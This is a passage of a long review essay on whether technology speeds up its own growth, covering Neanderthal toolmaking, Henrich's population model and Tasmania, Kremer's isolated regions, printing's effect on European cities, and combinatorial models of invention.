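The more often groups died out, the less change accumulated. The population also had fewer variants overall, and its groups typically differed less from one another. At the highest extinction rate, one group in ten disappeared every generation. When copying mistakes were rare, this slowed change about as much as having everybody copy the majority. A new variant usually exists in only one group at first, so it vanishes if that group does, and the colonists who replace the group make the region more uniform. A smaller total population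 may also hold back invention, but it doesn't explain this slowdown, because every group returns to 25 people within a generation.

Premo and Kuhn give several reasons to think Neanderthal groups were fragile. Genetic evidence suggests that Neanderthals lived in small, scattered populations. They ate a lot of meat, and carnivores go extinct more often than herbivores. When glaciers advanced, the people of northern Europe probably died out locally instead of moving south.

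The model covers only traits that don't affect survival, such as slightly different ways of working a stone. It can help explain why styles stayed the same, but a clearly better weapon would help the group that had it and might spread before that group died out. The model also leaves out learning between groups. Premo and Kuhn suspect that above some level of contact, local extinctions could increase diversity instead of reducing it. They did not estimate how often real groups died out, and they accept that mental differences may also have mattered. Their result shows that inventive people could have left a record of slow change, but it doesn't show that these people were inventive.

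### Were Neanderthals poor inventors?

Neanderthals' reputation comes largely from comparing them with people who came after them. The Upper Palaeolithic, with its art, ornaments and many new tools, began in Europe as modern humans arrived, and Neanderthals disappeared about 40,000 years ago. Villa and Roebroeks (2014), in *Neandertal Demise*, argue that it is fairer to compare Neanderthals with modern humans who lived at the same time, in Africa and the Near East between 200,000 and 40,000 years ago. They reviewed eleven explanations for why Neanderthals disappeared, including limited capacity for innovation, worse weapons and a narrow diet, and found that the archaeological evidence supported none of them.

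Researchers judged how fast technology changed by comparing how long different toolmaking traditions lasted. They usually contrasted the traditions of Neanderthals and their ancestors with two from South Africa, Still Bay and Howiesons Poort, each of which seemed to have lasted no more than 10,000 years.

| Tradition | Place | Approximate dates (years ago) |
|---|---|---|
| Mousterian of Acheulean Tradition (Neanderthal) | South-west France | 70,000 to 40,000 |
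| Quina Mousterian (Neanderthal) | South-west France | 73,000 to 40,000 |
| Keilmessergruppen (Neanderthal) | Central Europe | 80,000 to 50,000 |
| Howiesons Poort (modern human) | Sibudu, South Africa | 65,000 to 62,000 |
| Howiesons Poort (modern human) | Diepkloof, South Africa | 105,000 to 52,500 |
| After Howiesons Poort (modern human) | Sibudu, South Africa | 58,500 to 38,600 |

The two entries for Howiesons Poort show why the comparison is difficult. If the dates from Sibudu are typical, modern humans replaced that tradition about ten times as fast as Neanderthals replaced theirs. If the disputed dates from Diepkloof are right, it lasted longer than any of the Neanderthal traditions. The tradition that followed Howiesons Poort lasted some 20,000 years, not much less than the 30,000 or so of its European counterparts. So Villa and Roebroeks have good evidence that Neanderthal toolmaking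 changed over time, but weaker evidence that it changed as fast as African toolmaking.

Their case is stronger for particular inventions. Neanderthals in Italy were fixing flint to handles with birch pitch by about 200,000 years ago. That is long before people in southern Africa mixed glues from plant gum, beeswax and ochre, about 70,000 years ago, which some archaeologists had treated as a sign of a modern mind. Pitch doesn't occur in nature, and according to Villa and Roebroeks, making it means heating bark to between 340 and 400°C while keeping out oxygen, although nobody knows exactly how Neanderthals did it. A lump of pitch from Königsaue in Germany, about 80,000 years old, still carries a fingerprint and the imprints of a stone tool and a wooden handle.

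Neanderthals also made specialized bone tools and used pigments and eagle claws, apparently before modern humans reached western Europe. About 60,000 years ago, Neanderthals at Combe Grenal in France made bladelets, very small blades that archaeologists had considered a mark of modern humans, though these were only about 5 percent of the stone tools in those layers. At Grotte Mandrin, also in France, a layer with bladelets and tiny points lies beneath five layers with ordinary flake tools, so later people at that site didn't keep up the technique.

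Several things, including pigments, ornaments and bone tools, appear only here and there among Neanderthals and their African contemporaries but became much more common after 40,000 years ago. Part of the apparent burst of invention was therefore the spread of existing techniques. In the model of local extinction, too, the loss of techniques holds technology back.

The Near East provides a further check because both Neanderthals and modern humans lived there. Modern humans occupied the region between about 130,000 and 80,000 years ago. They buried their dead and wore ornaments, but their stone tools were Middle Palaeolithic, the same broad technology that Neanderthals used. For the next 30,000 years or so, the only human fossils from the region are Neanderthal. Being a modern human was evidently not enough to bring rapid technical change.

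### Did bigger brains bring faster invention?

Many versions of the feedback loop involve the brain. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) uses human evolution to argue about what a self-improving AI could do. By the usual dates, evolution took about two million years to get from *Australopithecus*, an earlier ape-like ancestor, to *Homo erectus*, and about two million more, not ten times as long, to get to *Homo sapiens*. If every gain in intelligence were much harder than the one before, the second step should have taken far longer. Yudkowsky infers that gains in intelligence do not have steeply diminishing returns, though he calls this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified".

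Even if he is right, his argument is about how hard it was for natural selection to produce better brains. It does not show that better brains invented things faster, and Neanderthals give some reason to doubt that they did. Their brains were about as large as those of people today, but their technological change did not obviously speed up over some 300,000 years. Modern humans also took a long time to start farming. People with a modern skull shape may have lived in East Africa by 195,000 years ago, more than 180,000 years earlier.

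The archaeologist Richard Klein has proposed that a late genetic mutation reorganized the modern human brain and set off the expansion out of Africa. Villa and Roebroeks note that comparing Neanderthal and modern genomes might provide direct evidence for this, but the archaeological record can be explained without it. Such a mutation also couldn't explain why another 40,000 years passed before farming.

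Brains may have mattered more in the earlier rise. Paige and Perreault suggest that once people depended on complex techniques, natural selection favoured those who could learn them, which would have led to larger brains and longer childhoods. This is a feedback loop, but each cycle takes many generations because genes have to spread through a population. The loop may also have needed outside conditions to start it. *Agentic processes in cultural evolution* points to an increasingly unstable climate, which would have favoured animals that could learn from one another, and to the hands and large societies that human ancestors already had. These conditions could explain why the loop started in one lineage, which Stout and Hecht had found hard to explain. They would also mean that feedback was only part of the cause.

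Yudkowsky stresses that people made the gains from farming, science and computers without being able to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. He takes this as a reason to expect faster progress from an AI, which could improve its own hardware and software. It also means that growing brains did not cause technology to speed up over the past 10,000 years.

### Why early change looks slower than it was

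Stone Age technology seems to have changed more slowly than it did, because most of what people made has rotted. The oldest known wooden spears come from waterlogged sites in northern Europe where no oxygen reached them, and Paige points out that such conditions are probably absent at lower latitudes. Nobody knows whether people in Africa made similar spears much earlier. Alex Mesoudi, who studies cultural evolution at the University of Exeter, told Scientific American that ropes, nets and wooden structures might also predate the rise in stone tool complexity.

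Even the stone record is incomplete for the earliest period. *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* uses the spacing of known sites to estimate that human ancestors began making flaked stone tools about 3.9 million years ago, some 600,000 years before the oldest known tools. An earlier start would mean that the first improvements came even more slowly. But objects made of wood and fibre are missing from the record, and they probably included improvements that would make the pace look faster.

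Long intervals also hide change. Suppose toolmakers add two steps within 500 years and then change nothing for the next 99,500. An archaeologist who can date every century will find a burst of 0.4 steps per century, but one who has only the start and end of the period will calculate 0.002, a rate 200 times lower. If the toolmakers later abandon the two steps, the second archaeologist may see no change. When changes go back and forth at random, the net change grows only with the square root of time, so an interval a hundred times as long gives a measured rate ten times lower. Archaeologists can date recent sites more closely than ancient ones, so measured rates tend to rise towards the present even if people behaved the same way throughout.

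At the South African rock shelter of Sibudu, toolmaking changed faster than dating methods can detect. Conard and Will (2015), in *Examining the Causes and Consequences of Short-Term Behavioral Change*, studied more than 146,000 stone artefacts from eleven successive layers. The layers all date to about 58,000 years ago, too close in age for the available dating methods to separate, and probably built up over a few centuries. In that time, the share of stone from more than 10 kilometres away rose from almost zero to between 25 and 38 percent, and the toolmakers changed both how they struck flakes and which tools they made. An archaeologist with a single sample from the site would have recorded only one way of making tools and missed these changes.

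Mixing of this kind can also make technology look more complex than it was. If a layer contains objects left by several generations, archaeologists may combine techniques that no single person used together. The changes at Sibudu also don't show that technology improved, because toolmakers can switch quickly to a different stone and back again without ending up better equipped.

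## Do larger and better connected populations invent more?

Brain size explains little of the technological change since modern humans appeared, so many researchers have looked at population size instead. A bigger group has more potential inventors and more people who know each technique, so a technique is less likely to disappear when one of them dies. In *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich (2004) built the best-known model of this effect, in which a group's size determines whether it can keep a difficult skill.

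### How a shrinking group can lose a skill

In Henrich's model, N people learning a skill, such as making fishing nets, all try to copy the best net-maker of the previous generation. The typical learner falls short of that expert by an amount α (alpha), because the technique is hard to see, work out or remember. But results vary from learner to learner, by an amount β (beta), and through luck or experiment a few learners end up better than the expert. The next generation then copies the best of them.

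A larger group has more chances of producing a very lucky learner. Henrich assumes that the copies follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail on the high side, and finds that the average skill changes in each generation by

Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

Copying losses lower the average by α, while choosing the best person to copy raises it by an amount that grows with the logarithm of N. The two balance when N is e^(α/β − 0.577), which is the smallest group that can keep the skill. The table applies this to three made-up skills, using Henrich's example of a fall from 4,000 learners to 1,000. Changes are in units of β.

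| Skill | α/β | Smallest group that can keep it | Change per generation, 4,000 learners | Change per generation, 1,000 learners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 5 | 83 | +3.9 | +2.5 |
| Hard | 8 | 1,674 | +0.9 | −0.5 |
| Very hard | 9 | 4,550 | −0.1 | −1.5 |

When the group shrinks, it keeps improving at the easy skill but starts to lose the hard one. People get worse at the hard skill until they reach a version simple enough to sustain, such as a plain spear instead of a barbed one. Someone may well reinvent the better version occasionally, but it disappears again because too few people learn it well.

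N is the number of people who can learn from one another, which may be much larger than a single band. Two groups of 1,000 that meet often enough to copy each other's experts count as one population of 2,000, so losing contact can do as much damage as a fall in population.

### Did isolation cost the Tasmanians their tools?

Henrich built the model to explain Tasmania. People walked there from Australia about 34,000 years ago. Between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago, rising seas flooded the land bridge and left them 200 kilometres from the mainland, with no outside contact until European explorers arrived. By one estimate there were then about 4,000 Tasmanians. Henrich leaves out children and treats men and women as separate groups of learners because they did different work, which gives an N of about 1,000.

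The Tasmanians' toolkit had about 24 items. Aboriginal Australians across the strait had almost all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, spear-throwers and nets for catching birds. The Tasmanians had also given up some things. At a site called Rocky Cape, there was one bone tool for every three stone tools 7,000 years ago. By 4,000 years ago there was one for every fifteen, and soon afterwards there were no bone tools at all. Fish bones disappeared from sites across the island by 3,800 years ago. Meanwhile, the stone tools became somewhat smaller and finer, as the model predicts for an easier skill.

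Several archaeologists think the Tasmanians gave these things up because they were no longer worth the effort. In Henrich's account of the debate, Allen argues that seals and seabirds made fishing unnecessary, and Vanderwal argues that grease and ochre protected people from the cold better than clothes did. Bassett doubts that the Tasmanians ever fished much, since the fish bones could have come from the stomachs of seals they butchered.

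Henrich replies by pointing to Tierra del Fuego, at the tip of South America, which is farther south than Tasmania and has similarly cold winds. Its people also lived on seals, birds and shellfish, but they fished with nets and barbed spears, sewed capes and leggings, and made bone-tipped arrows in a 14-step process. They were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and kept in touch with larger groups to the north. The comparison is a good answer to the claim that a cold coast makes such tools pointless, but it is weaker evidence for the model because the two places differ in many other ways.

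Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, object that if isolation had made the Tasmanians lose their most difficult skills first, they should have stopped weaving baskets before they stopped making bone points. Bone points are the only kind of artefact they are known to have given up, and these are easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough surface. Afterwards, the Tasmanians still wove baskets and built waterproof shelters, which are harder to make.

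Henrich, Boyd and colleagues reply in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* (2016) that researchers have to consider the whole set of skills to which a tool belonged. Wear marks suggest that people used some of the bone tools to make warm clothing. The hard skill may therefore have been tailoring, and the bone tools may have disappeared once nobody needed them. This is hard to check because hide clothing rots. The two sides also disagree about boats. Vaesen and colleagues credit the Tasmanians with seaworthy bark canoes, while Henrich describes crude rafts that women had to pull along as they swam.

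The evidence that Tasmanians lost many skills is therefore thin. Henrich describes much of his list as things they had "lost, or never developed", and tools they never made, such as the boomerang, don't count as losses. There is much better evidence that this small, isolated population ended up with few tools, and that matters just as much for whether larger populations invent more.

### Five regions cut off by the sea

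The rising seas also separated the Old World, the Americas and Australia. In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), Kremer treats this as a natural experiment. If every region began with the same technology and the same number of people per square kilometre, the largest region had the most potential inventors. By 1500, soon after Columbus restored contact, it should have had the best technology and, since the economy was Malthusian, the densest population.

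| Region | Land area (km²) | People around 1500 | People per km² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 million | 407 million | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 million | 14 million | 0.36 |
| Australia | 7.7 million | 200,000 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 68,000 | 1,200 to 5,000 | 0.018 to 0.074 |
| Flinders Island | 680 | 0 | 0 |

Kremer ranks the technology of four regions in the same order as their land area: the Old World, the Americas with their cities and calendars, mainland Australia, and Tasmania. Flinders Island, near Tasmania, comes last. Its people died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. Kremer's text gives its area as 680 square kilometres and his table gives ten times that, but it is the smallest of the five on either figure. There are 24 ways to rank four regions, so if land area made no difference, the chance of the first four falling in this order would be 1 in 24. With Flinders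 Island included, the chance is 1 in 120.

Those odds are evidence against coincidence, but they don't rule out other causes that go with land area. A larger region has more climates and wild species, so it is more likely to contain plants and animals worth domesticating. The Old World had wheat, cattle and horses. The Americas had maize, but the largest animal that people domesticated there was the llama. Australians kept no livestock and, in Kremer's description, lived by hunting and gathering. Differences in crops and animals alone would probably have ranked the three largest regions in the same order. Kremer discusses land quality only briefly, noting that more than half of Australia is desert, which may be why it was no more densely settled than Tasmania.

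Smaller comparisons help separate these explanations. Neither Tasmania nor the nearest part of Australia had farming, so crops and livestock can't explain the gap between their toolkits. Britain lost its land bridge to Europe around 5500 BCE and, according to Kremer, fell behind. Immigrants brought farming around 4000 BCE and metalworking around 2300 BCE. The late start in farming is weak evidence that Britain had too few inventors, since it had no wild wheat to domesticate. But it did have copper and tin, which people began to use only when newcomers showed them how.

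Kremer also tried to predict the population densities themselves. He started every region at about 0.03 people per square kilometre in 10,000 BCE and chose the rate of invention per person that would bring the Old World to 4.85 by 1500. The same rate gives 0.031 for Tasmania and 0.034 for Australia, which is roughly right, but only 0.056 for the Americas, less than a sixth of the real figure. It also implies that the Old World's population was growing by almost 1.4 percent a year in 1500 and would become infinite around 1573. By Kremer's own figures, world population grew by about 0.25 percent a year in the sixteenth century. The order of the regions supports his argument better than the predicted densities do.

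### Do bigger populations have better toolkits?

In a Malthusian economy, better tools let the population grow, so toolkits and populations would grow together even if the extra people invented nothing. This is a problem for any study that simply compares the two. Using land area instead of population avoids the problem, because better tools can't enlarge a continent.

*Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (Kline and Boyd, 2010) compares the fishing tools of ten Pacific island groups around the time of European contact. It counts the kinds of tool and the working parts of each. In examples given by the science writer Matt Ridley, a stick for prying clams off a reef scored 1 and a bamboo crab trap with a baited lever scored 16. Islands with more people had more kinds of tools and more complicated ones. Islands suit the theory well because the sea limits contact, so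 an island's population is closer than a mainland region's to the number of people who could learn from one another. But with only ten cases, it is hard to test other explanations.

*Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* found a similar pattern in 40 small-scale societies that produced their own food. Population accounted for 27 percent of the variation in the number of tool types and 39 percent of the variation in the total number of tool parts, with these measures on logarithmic scales. The risk of food running out had no significant effect.

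Among hunter-gatherers, risk seems to matter more. *Tool use as adaptation* describes a study that found richer toolkits among North American groups of the sixteenth to eighteenth centuries where the food supply was less reliable. A specialized trap or harpoon may be worth the trouble when a failed hunt could mean starvation. *Cultural complexity and complexity evolution* (2020) states that all the data on hunter-gatherers' tools support this explanation and contradict models like Henrich's.

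Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that tested population against at least one rival explanation. Two supported an effect of population and six didn't. Henrich and colleagues dispute the count, saying that three of the six use the same or very similar data and that another contains no empirical test. They also object to the population figures used. Native groups in western North America exchanged baskets, obsidian and shell money over long distances, so the few hundred people in one community were only a small part of the population that shared techniques.

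The objection is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test. Whenever a study finds no effect, supporters can say the researchers drew the population boundary in the wrong place. To avoid this, supporters would need to measure contact before looking at the tools. Languages may offer clearer boundaries. Henrich and colleagues cite a study of Polynesian languages in which larger populations gained words faster and smaller ones lost them faster.

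### Population and the Upper Palaeolithic

Adam Powell, Stephen Shennan and Mark Thomas (2009) used population to explain why Upper Palaeolithic tools and art appeared at different times in different regions. In their model, as Vaesen and colleagues describe it, children learn a skill from a parent and may then improve by copying someone else. Skilled people attract more learners. Simulated groups built up more skill when the population was denser or when people moved between groups more often.

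To test the model, Powell and his co-authors estimated how densely people lived in Europe when the Upper Palaeolithic began there. They then used mitochondrial DNA to estimate when other regions reached the same density. The dates fitted the archaeology in some regions but not in southern, central or northern Asia.

Vaesen and colleagues cite newer genetic estimates that fit much worse. In these, Africa's population was shrinking between 90,000 and 75,000 years ago, when the new behaviour appeared there, and Europe's was at a historic low when the Upper Palaeolithic began there. Henrich and colleagues answer that such estimates reflect how much a population mixes as well as its size. Groups that stay apart preserve more genetic diversity, which makes the whole population look larger, but their isolation should slow technological progress. This is a good reason to distrust the newer estimates.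 It is also a reason for caution about the original test, even though Powell and his co-authors relied only on regions with some evidence of mixing.

### What happens in the laboratory?

Experimenters set the size of each group, so they know that better tools didn't cause the larger population. Maxime Derex and colleagues (2013) recruited 366 male students, according to Science News Explores' *Bigger groups make better tools*. The groups saw how to make a simple tool that earned little and a complicated one that earned more but was easier to get wrong. Henrich and colleagues, who include Derex, report that small groups were much more likely to fall back on the simple tool and lose the complicated one for good.

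Andersson and Read (2014), in *Group size and cultural complexity*, reanalysed the data and concluded the opposite, that larger groups had done worse. Even if the original reading is right, *Complexity and technological evolution* points out that the experiment tested only whether groups could keep a complex technology, not whether they would make technology more complex.

In other experiments, with knots and jigsaw puzzles, larger groups mostly did better. But *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* found the opposite with paper planes. Participants could learn from one, two or four earlier participants, and planes flew farther over successive generations only when there was one. Even then, the improvement was about the same as for people working alone. Larger groups did have better planes to copy, but an exploratory analysis suggested that people had trouble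 keeping so many examples in mind, which made them worse at picking out the good ones. The effect of going from one example to four may not tell us much about going from 1,000 people to 4,000, but Henrich's model does leave out the difficulty of finding the expert.

Henrich and colleagues describe a study in Tonga that applied the model to a real craft. The researcher, Bell, observed women learning a weaving technique that Tongans had lost after European contact and were reconstructing from a tattered museum specimen. The weavers' skills followed the Gumbel curve that Henrich had assumed, and Bell's estimates of α and β suggested that the women could lose the technique again if their teachers weren't skilled enough.

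### Whom do people copy?

Vaesen and colleagues' main theoretical objection is that people don't all copy the best person in their society. In simulations where everyone copies a parent or everyone copies the majority, larger populations are no more skilled than smaller ones.

Henrich had considered learning from parents in 2004. He found that if people copy the expert only a fraction p of the time and otherwise copy their parents, skill changes more slowly but the smallest workable group stays the same size. However, his equation gives this result only because children lose nothing, on average, when they copy their parents. If they lose as much as they do when copying an expert, the same derivation gives

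Δz = −α + β(0.577 + p·ln N)

For the hard skill in the table, the smallest group is about 1,700 people if everyone copies the expert and about 2.8 million if only half do. So the argument depends heavily on how people in small societies really learn.

Vaesen and colleagues cite several studies in which people learned mainly from their parents. Henrich and colleagues argue that the same literature supports two-stage learning, in which children learn the basics at home and later learn from someone more skilled. The Aka, foragers in central Africa, told researchers that they had learned most skills from a parent, but boys and young men also learned hunting from great elephant hunters. Two-stage learning seems more realistic than learning only from parents or only from others. Population size would still matter, because a learner in a larger society is more likely to meet someone clearly better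 than their parents.

The definition of complexity matters too. Henrich counts a skill as complex if it is hard to copy. In *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture*, Adrien Querbes, Krist Vaesen and Wybo Houkes follow Herbert Simon and define complexity by how much a skill's parts depend on one another. They represent a technique as a string of zeros and ones, with one digit for each part or action. Learners copy the string from someone in the previous generation, and each digit has a small chance of changing.

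With 50 digits and a 1 percent error rate, about 40 percent of copies contain at least one mistake. Each mistake affects only one part if the parts are independent, but if every part depends on 30 others, a single mistake also changes how well about 30 other parts work and can easily ruin a good design. When techniques were simple, populations of 500 did better than populations of 10 after 100 generations, but with the highly interdependent technique, even a population of 10,000 did no better than one of 10.

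That result came from a version of the model in which skilled people were only somewhat more likely to attract learners. When everyone copied the single best person, larger populations kept their advantage unless copying errors were frequent. Henrich and colleagues therefore count the study as support. They add that in the first version, errors destroy intricate techniques so quickly that nobody could have developed them. Real toolmakers can also notice that a copy doesn't work and try again, which the simulated learners never do.

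### How much does each extra person add?

Even if larger populations invent more, whether technology speeds up depends on the strength of the effect. In Kremer's model, doubling the population doubles the growth rate of technology. In Henrich's model, doubling the number of learners adds only 0.69β to the gain in each generation, however many learners there already are. For the easy skill in the table, increasing the number of learners from 1,000 to a million would speed up progress less than fourfold.

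That could still produce acceleration. If each unit of skill lets the land feed a fixed percentage more people, and the number of learners rises to match, then a population above the minimum workable size grows at an ever-rising rate, though too slowly to become infinite in finite time. In a population below that size, skill and numbers shrink together. But better techniques are often harder to learn, which raises α/β. If α/β rises as fast as the logarithm of the population, growth doesn't speed up at all.

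Contact between groups may affect invention more than population size alone, because people can combine inventions that different groups made separately. *Greater than the sum of its parts?* models several populations that each develop their own techniques, which migrants carry between them. Some of the combinations let the land support more people, who then invent more. In this model, a small change in population has a disproportionately large effect on the number of techniques.

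The bow and arrow shows how much a group's technology can depend on its neighbours. Henrich and colleagues note that hunters in prehistoric Texas got it from other groups after it had been spreading through North America for several thousand years. People in Australia never invented it in some 50,000 years.

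## Did writing, printing and the growing stock of ideas make invention faster?

Larger groups seem to invent more partly because each person can learn from more people. Language, writing and printing also let each person learn from more people, even when the population doesn't grow. A reader can learn from someone who lives far away or died centuries ago. If learning from more people speeds up invention, each of these tools should have helped bring the next one sooner.

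In *Cultural Evolutionary Tipping Points in the Storage and Transmission of Information*, Bentley and O'Brien (2012) describe three tipping points in human history, or thresholds past which a small change alters a system permanently. The three are language, the storage of information outside the brain, and machines that store and process information without people. Bentley and O'Brien argue that after the third, people no longer hold back the growth of knowledge. But they also think the Internet may be giving people more information than they can sort through.

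### What each tool changed

Language let people pass on know-how that is hard to learn by watching. But it left no fossils, so nobody knows when it began, and nobody can compare toolmaking before and after it.

Writing let people store information outside the brain. A clay tablet can outlast its writer and record more figures than anyone could remember. In *The Digital Era* (Donald 2014), the psychologist Merlin Donald points out that writing is only about 5,000 years old, far too recent for the brain to have evolved for it. Yet almost any child can learn to read, including children whose language has never had a script. Literacy could therefore spread without the genetic change that the feedback between tools and brain size required.

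Printing made books cheaper. Before 1450, copying a Bible by hand took a man about a year, according to *The impact of the printing press in Europe* (2024), a set of university lecture slides. Between 1450 and 1500, the price of books fell by two-thirds.

From the 1660s, scientific societies and journals, such as the Royal Society in London and its *Philosophical Transactions*, published accounts of experiments. Readers who had never met the experimenter could then repeat the work, dispute it or build on it.

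The Industrial Revolution is the first period in which income figures plainly show faster growth, and it came long after most of these tools.

| Tool | Approximate start | Time until the Industrial Revolution |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Unknown | At least tens of thousands of years |
| Writing | 3300 BCE | 5,000 years |
| Printing in Europe | 1450 | 300 years |
| Scientific journals | 1665 | 100 years |

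The delays get shorter, but that would be true of any list in date order, because they all end at the same date. The length of some delays matters more. Writing existed for five thousand years before the industrial revolution, which did not happen until other things had changed too. Movable type was not enough either. China had it by about 1000 CE, more than four centuries before Gutenberg, though it saved less work there because the script had thousands of characters.

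### Did cities with printing presses grow faster?

Printing gives the best test because historians know roughly when each European city got a press. Economists had looked for an effect of printing on productivity or income per head across whole economies and found none. Dittmar (2011), in *Information Technology and Economic Change*, looked at individual cities instead.

He identified 205 cities that had a press by 1500, about one in nine of the historic cities in the countries he covered. Few cities have income records, so he measured population growth instead. This is a reasonable stand-in because deaths outnumbered births in early modern cities, so a city could grow only by attracting migrants, usually with better wages and opportunities.

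Dittmar then compared cities with and without early presses, allowing for differences in size, location, universities, political status and local institutions. The two groups grew at about the same rate between 1400 and 1500, but the cities with presses grew about 21 percent more between 1500 and 1600.

Printers might still have picked cities that were about to boom. To account for this, Dittmar used each city's distance from Mainz, where Gutenberg set up his press around 1450. The method of casting metal type was a trade secret, which Gutenberg's apprentices and their own apprentices carried to other cities. Cities near Mainz were therefore more likely to get an early press, whatever their prospects. Distance from Mainz did not predict how fast a city grew before 1500, but in the following century the closer cities grew faster. If printing was the only reason they did, an early press raised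 a city's growth over the century by about 78 percentage points. That estimate is very imprecise, with a margin of error running from almost no effect to a tripling in size.

Zhao (2023), in *Rethinking “Distance From”*, doubts that distance from Mainz mattered for long, because by 1480 more than 120 cities in what are now 12 countries already had presses. Zhao also tested this kind of method on simulated outcomes that depended only on distance from one random point. Distance from a different point still looked statistically significant 94 percent of the time. Neighbouring places tend to resemble each other, so distance from almost anywhere can appear to matter.

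Most of Zhao's tests concern Wittenberg and the spread of Protestantism. Dittmar had already tried replacing Mainz with Amsterdam, London, Paris, Venice and Wittenberg in turn, and none of them gave a significant effect, which answers part of the criticism. But Zhao also notes that a city's latitude and longitude already determine its distance from any given point. When a regression includes all three, as Dittmar's does, it is unclear what the figure for distance measures. The simpler comparison, which gave the 21 percent figure, is easier to trust.

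That average combines very different results for ports and inland cities. Among the 202 cities with complete population records, ports with early presses grew about four times as large, relative to their size in 1500, as ports without them. Only 16 ports had early presses, so a few cities could strongly influence this result. Inland cities with presses gained about 10 percent, too little to distinguish from chance.

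Dittmar's explanation is that people learned how to trade from printed books. The first known printed mathematics book, published in Treviso in 1478, prepared young men for business. Later manuals explained bookkeeping, interest and currency conversion, and ports offered the most chances to use those skills. This is good evidence that cheap books spread useful knowledge, but weaker evidence that they sped up invention. Dittmar thinks printing did less for industrial techniques, which mostly spread when skilled workers moved. Printers kept even their own technique out of print at first, and the first known published instructions for casting type date from 1540, some 90 years after Gutenberg's invention.

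For technology to speed itself up, printing would also have had to raise the growth rate permanently. In the cities with complete records, the advantage of an early press was about 40 percent in the sixteenth century, 14 percent in the seventeenth and 21 percent in the eighteenth, but the last two figures are not statistically significant. This looks more like a single gain than a lasting acceleration, although the comparison became less informative as other cities acquired presses. War also disrupted printing, which had helped to spread the Reformation. During the religious wars that followed, the output of German presses fell by roughly 80 percent.

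Printing improved more slowly after its early years. By one estimate Dittmar cites, Dutch book prices fell by two-thirds in the first 50 years, then took another 300 years to halve.

### Do more scientific papers mean faster progress?

Scientific publication has accelerated by at least one measure. Lutz Bornmann and Rüdiger Mutz (2015) counted works published since the mid-1600s that modern papers cite. The number grew by less than 1 percent a year until the middle of the eighteenth century, by 2 to 3 percent until the period between the world wars, and by 8 to 9 percent from then until 2010. But scientists mostly cite recent work, so this count favors recent years, as lists of great inventions do. In 2021 Bornmann, Mutz and Robin Haunschild counted the publications in several databases and found average growth of about 4 percent a year, or a doubling roughly every 17 years.

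More papers do not necessarily mean faster progress. The number of papers rises when there are more scientists, even if each discovers no more than before. It also rises when researchers split the same results among several shorter papers, which helps anyone whose career depends on how many papers they publish.

The average new idea may also raise productivity by a smaller percentage than earlier ideas did. *Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones 2022) compares two theories of how ideas raise productivity. In an older model by the economist Samuel Kortum, each valuable idea improves productivity by a similar percentage on average, so steady growth needs only a constant flow of them, such as 40,000 a year in 1915, 1950 and 1985 alike. In Jones's model, the percentage improvement shrinks as technology advances, so steady growth needs an ever-larger flow. Jones finds that patents and academic publications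 have risen substantially, which fits his model better. If he is right, the number of papers has to grow exponentially to keep progress at a constant rate.

### Invention by combining old ideas

Jones describes Gutenberg's press as a combination of movable type, paper, ink, advances in metalworking and a wine press. If inventions are combinations, each new invention is also a possible component of later ones. With n components there are n(n−1)/2 pairs, so 10 components give 45 pairs and 100 give 4,950, about a hundred times as many.

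Suppose a fixed share of the pairs yields something new each year. Yearly progress is then roughly proportional to n², and the growth rate to n. In the terms used earlier, φ is 2 and the growth exponent B is 1, well above the threshold for acceleration. This is the strongest theoretical reason to expect knowledge to speed up its own growth even if the population stays the same.

The economist W. Brian Arthur and the computer scientist Wolfgang Polak tried the process on a computer. They used logic circuits because, as Arthur explains in *An Experiment in Evolution*, a computer can easily check whether a circuit works but could hardly determine whether papermaking combined with an industrial chemical process would do anything useful. In *The Evolution of Technology within a Simple Computer Model* (2004), Arthur and Polak gave their program a list of useful tasks for circuits to perform. The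 program combined simple circuits, kept any combination that met a need, and made it available as a part for later circuits. It produced complicated circuits only after it had found simpler ones to build them from. The experiment supports the idea that inventions depend on earlier inventions. But it is weak evidence of how fast people would find useful combinations, because the program tried them at computer speed.

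Steel, Hordijk and Kauffman (2019), in *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation*, study the pace directly. They start from this equation:

M(t+1) = M(t) + Σ αᵢ·C(M(t), i)

M is the number of different goods or tools, C(M, i) is the number of ways to choose i of them, and αᵢ is the chance that any particular set of i items leads to a new one in a given step. The sum covers sets of every size, from one item to all M. In the main example, the chance is 1 percent for a single item, 1 in 10,000 for a pair, and 1 in a million for a set of three. The expected number of new items per step is then 1.01^M − 1. Steel and colleagues make the process random and start it with 10 items, with the following results.

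| Items | New items per step | Growth rate per step | Average steps left until infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 1.0% | 242 |
| 50 | 0.64 | 1.3% | 95 |
| 100 | 1.7 | 1.7% | 47 |
| 200 | 6.3 | 3.2% | 15 |
| 500 | 144 | 29% | 0.7 |

About four-fifths of the time passes before there are 100 items. During this period the number of items grows by more than 1 percent per step, and the growth rate slowly rises, but the period looks flat on a graph that runs into the thousands. The "explosion" needs no new cause, such as better institutions or a change in the brain.

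Steel and colleagues also ran a version in which each item had a 1 percent chance of disappearing at each step. The number of items still exploded in seven of ten runs, but in the other three every item disappeared. Collections that reached about 100 items began growing rapidly soon afterwards, while smaller ones could either grow or die out. Isolated societies may have faced a similar danger if they lost techniques about as often as they invented them.

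### What stops the explosion?

The equation doesn't include the number of people trying out combinations. With 100 items there are about 10^30 possible combinations, and the equation assumes that every one has a chance of succeeding at every step, though no real population could try so many.

Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, argues that the main limit on progress is how many ideas an economy can turn into something usable. He compares invention to crossing existing plant varieties to breed better ones. Breeders soon have more possible crosses than they can grow and test, and in his model an economy eventually has more possible ideas than it can develop.

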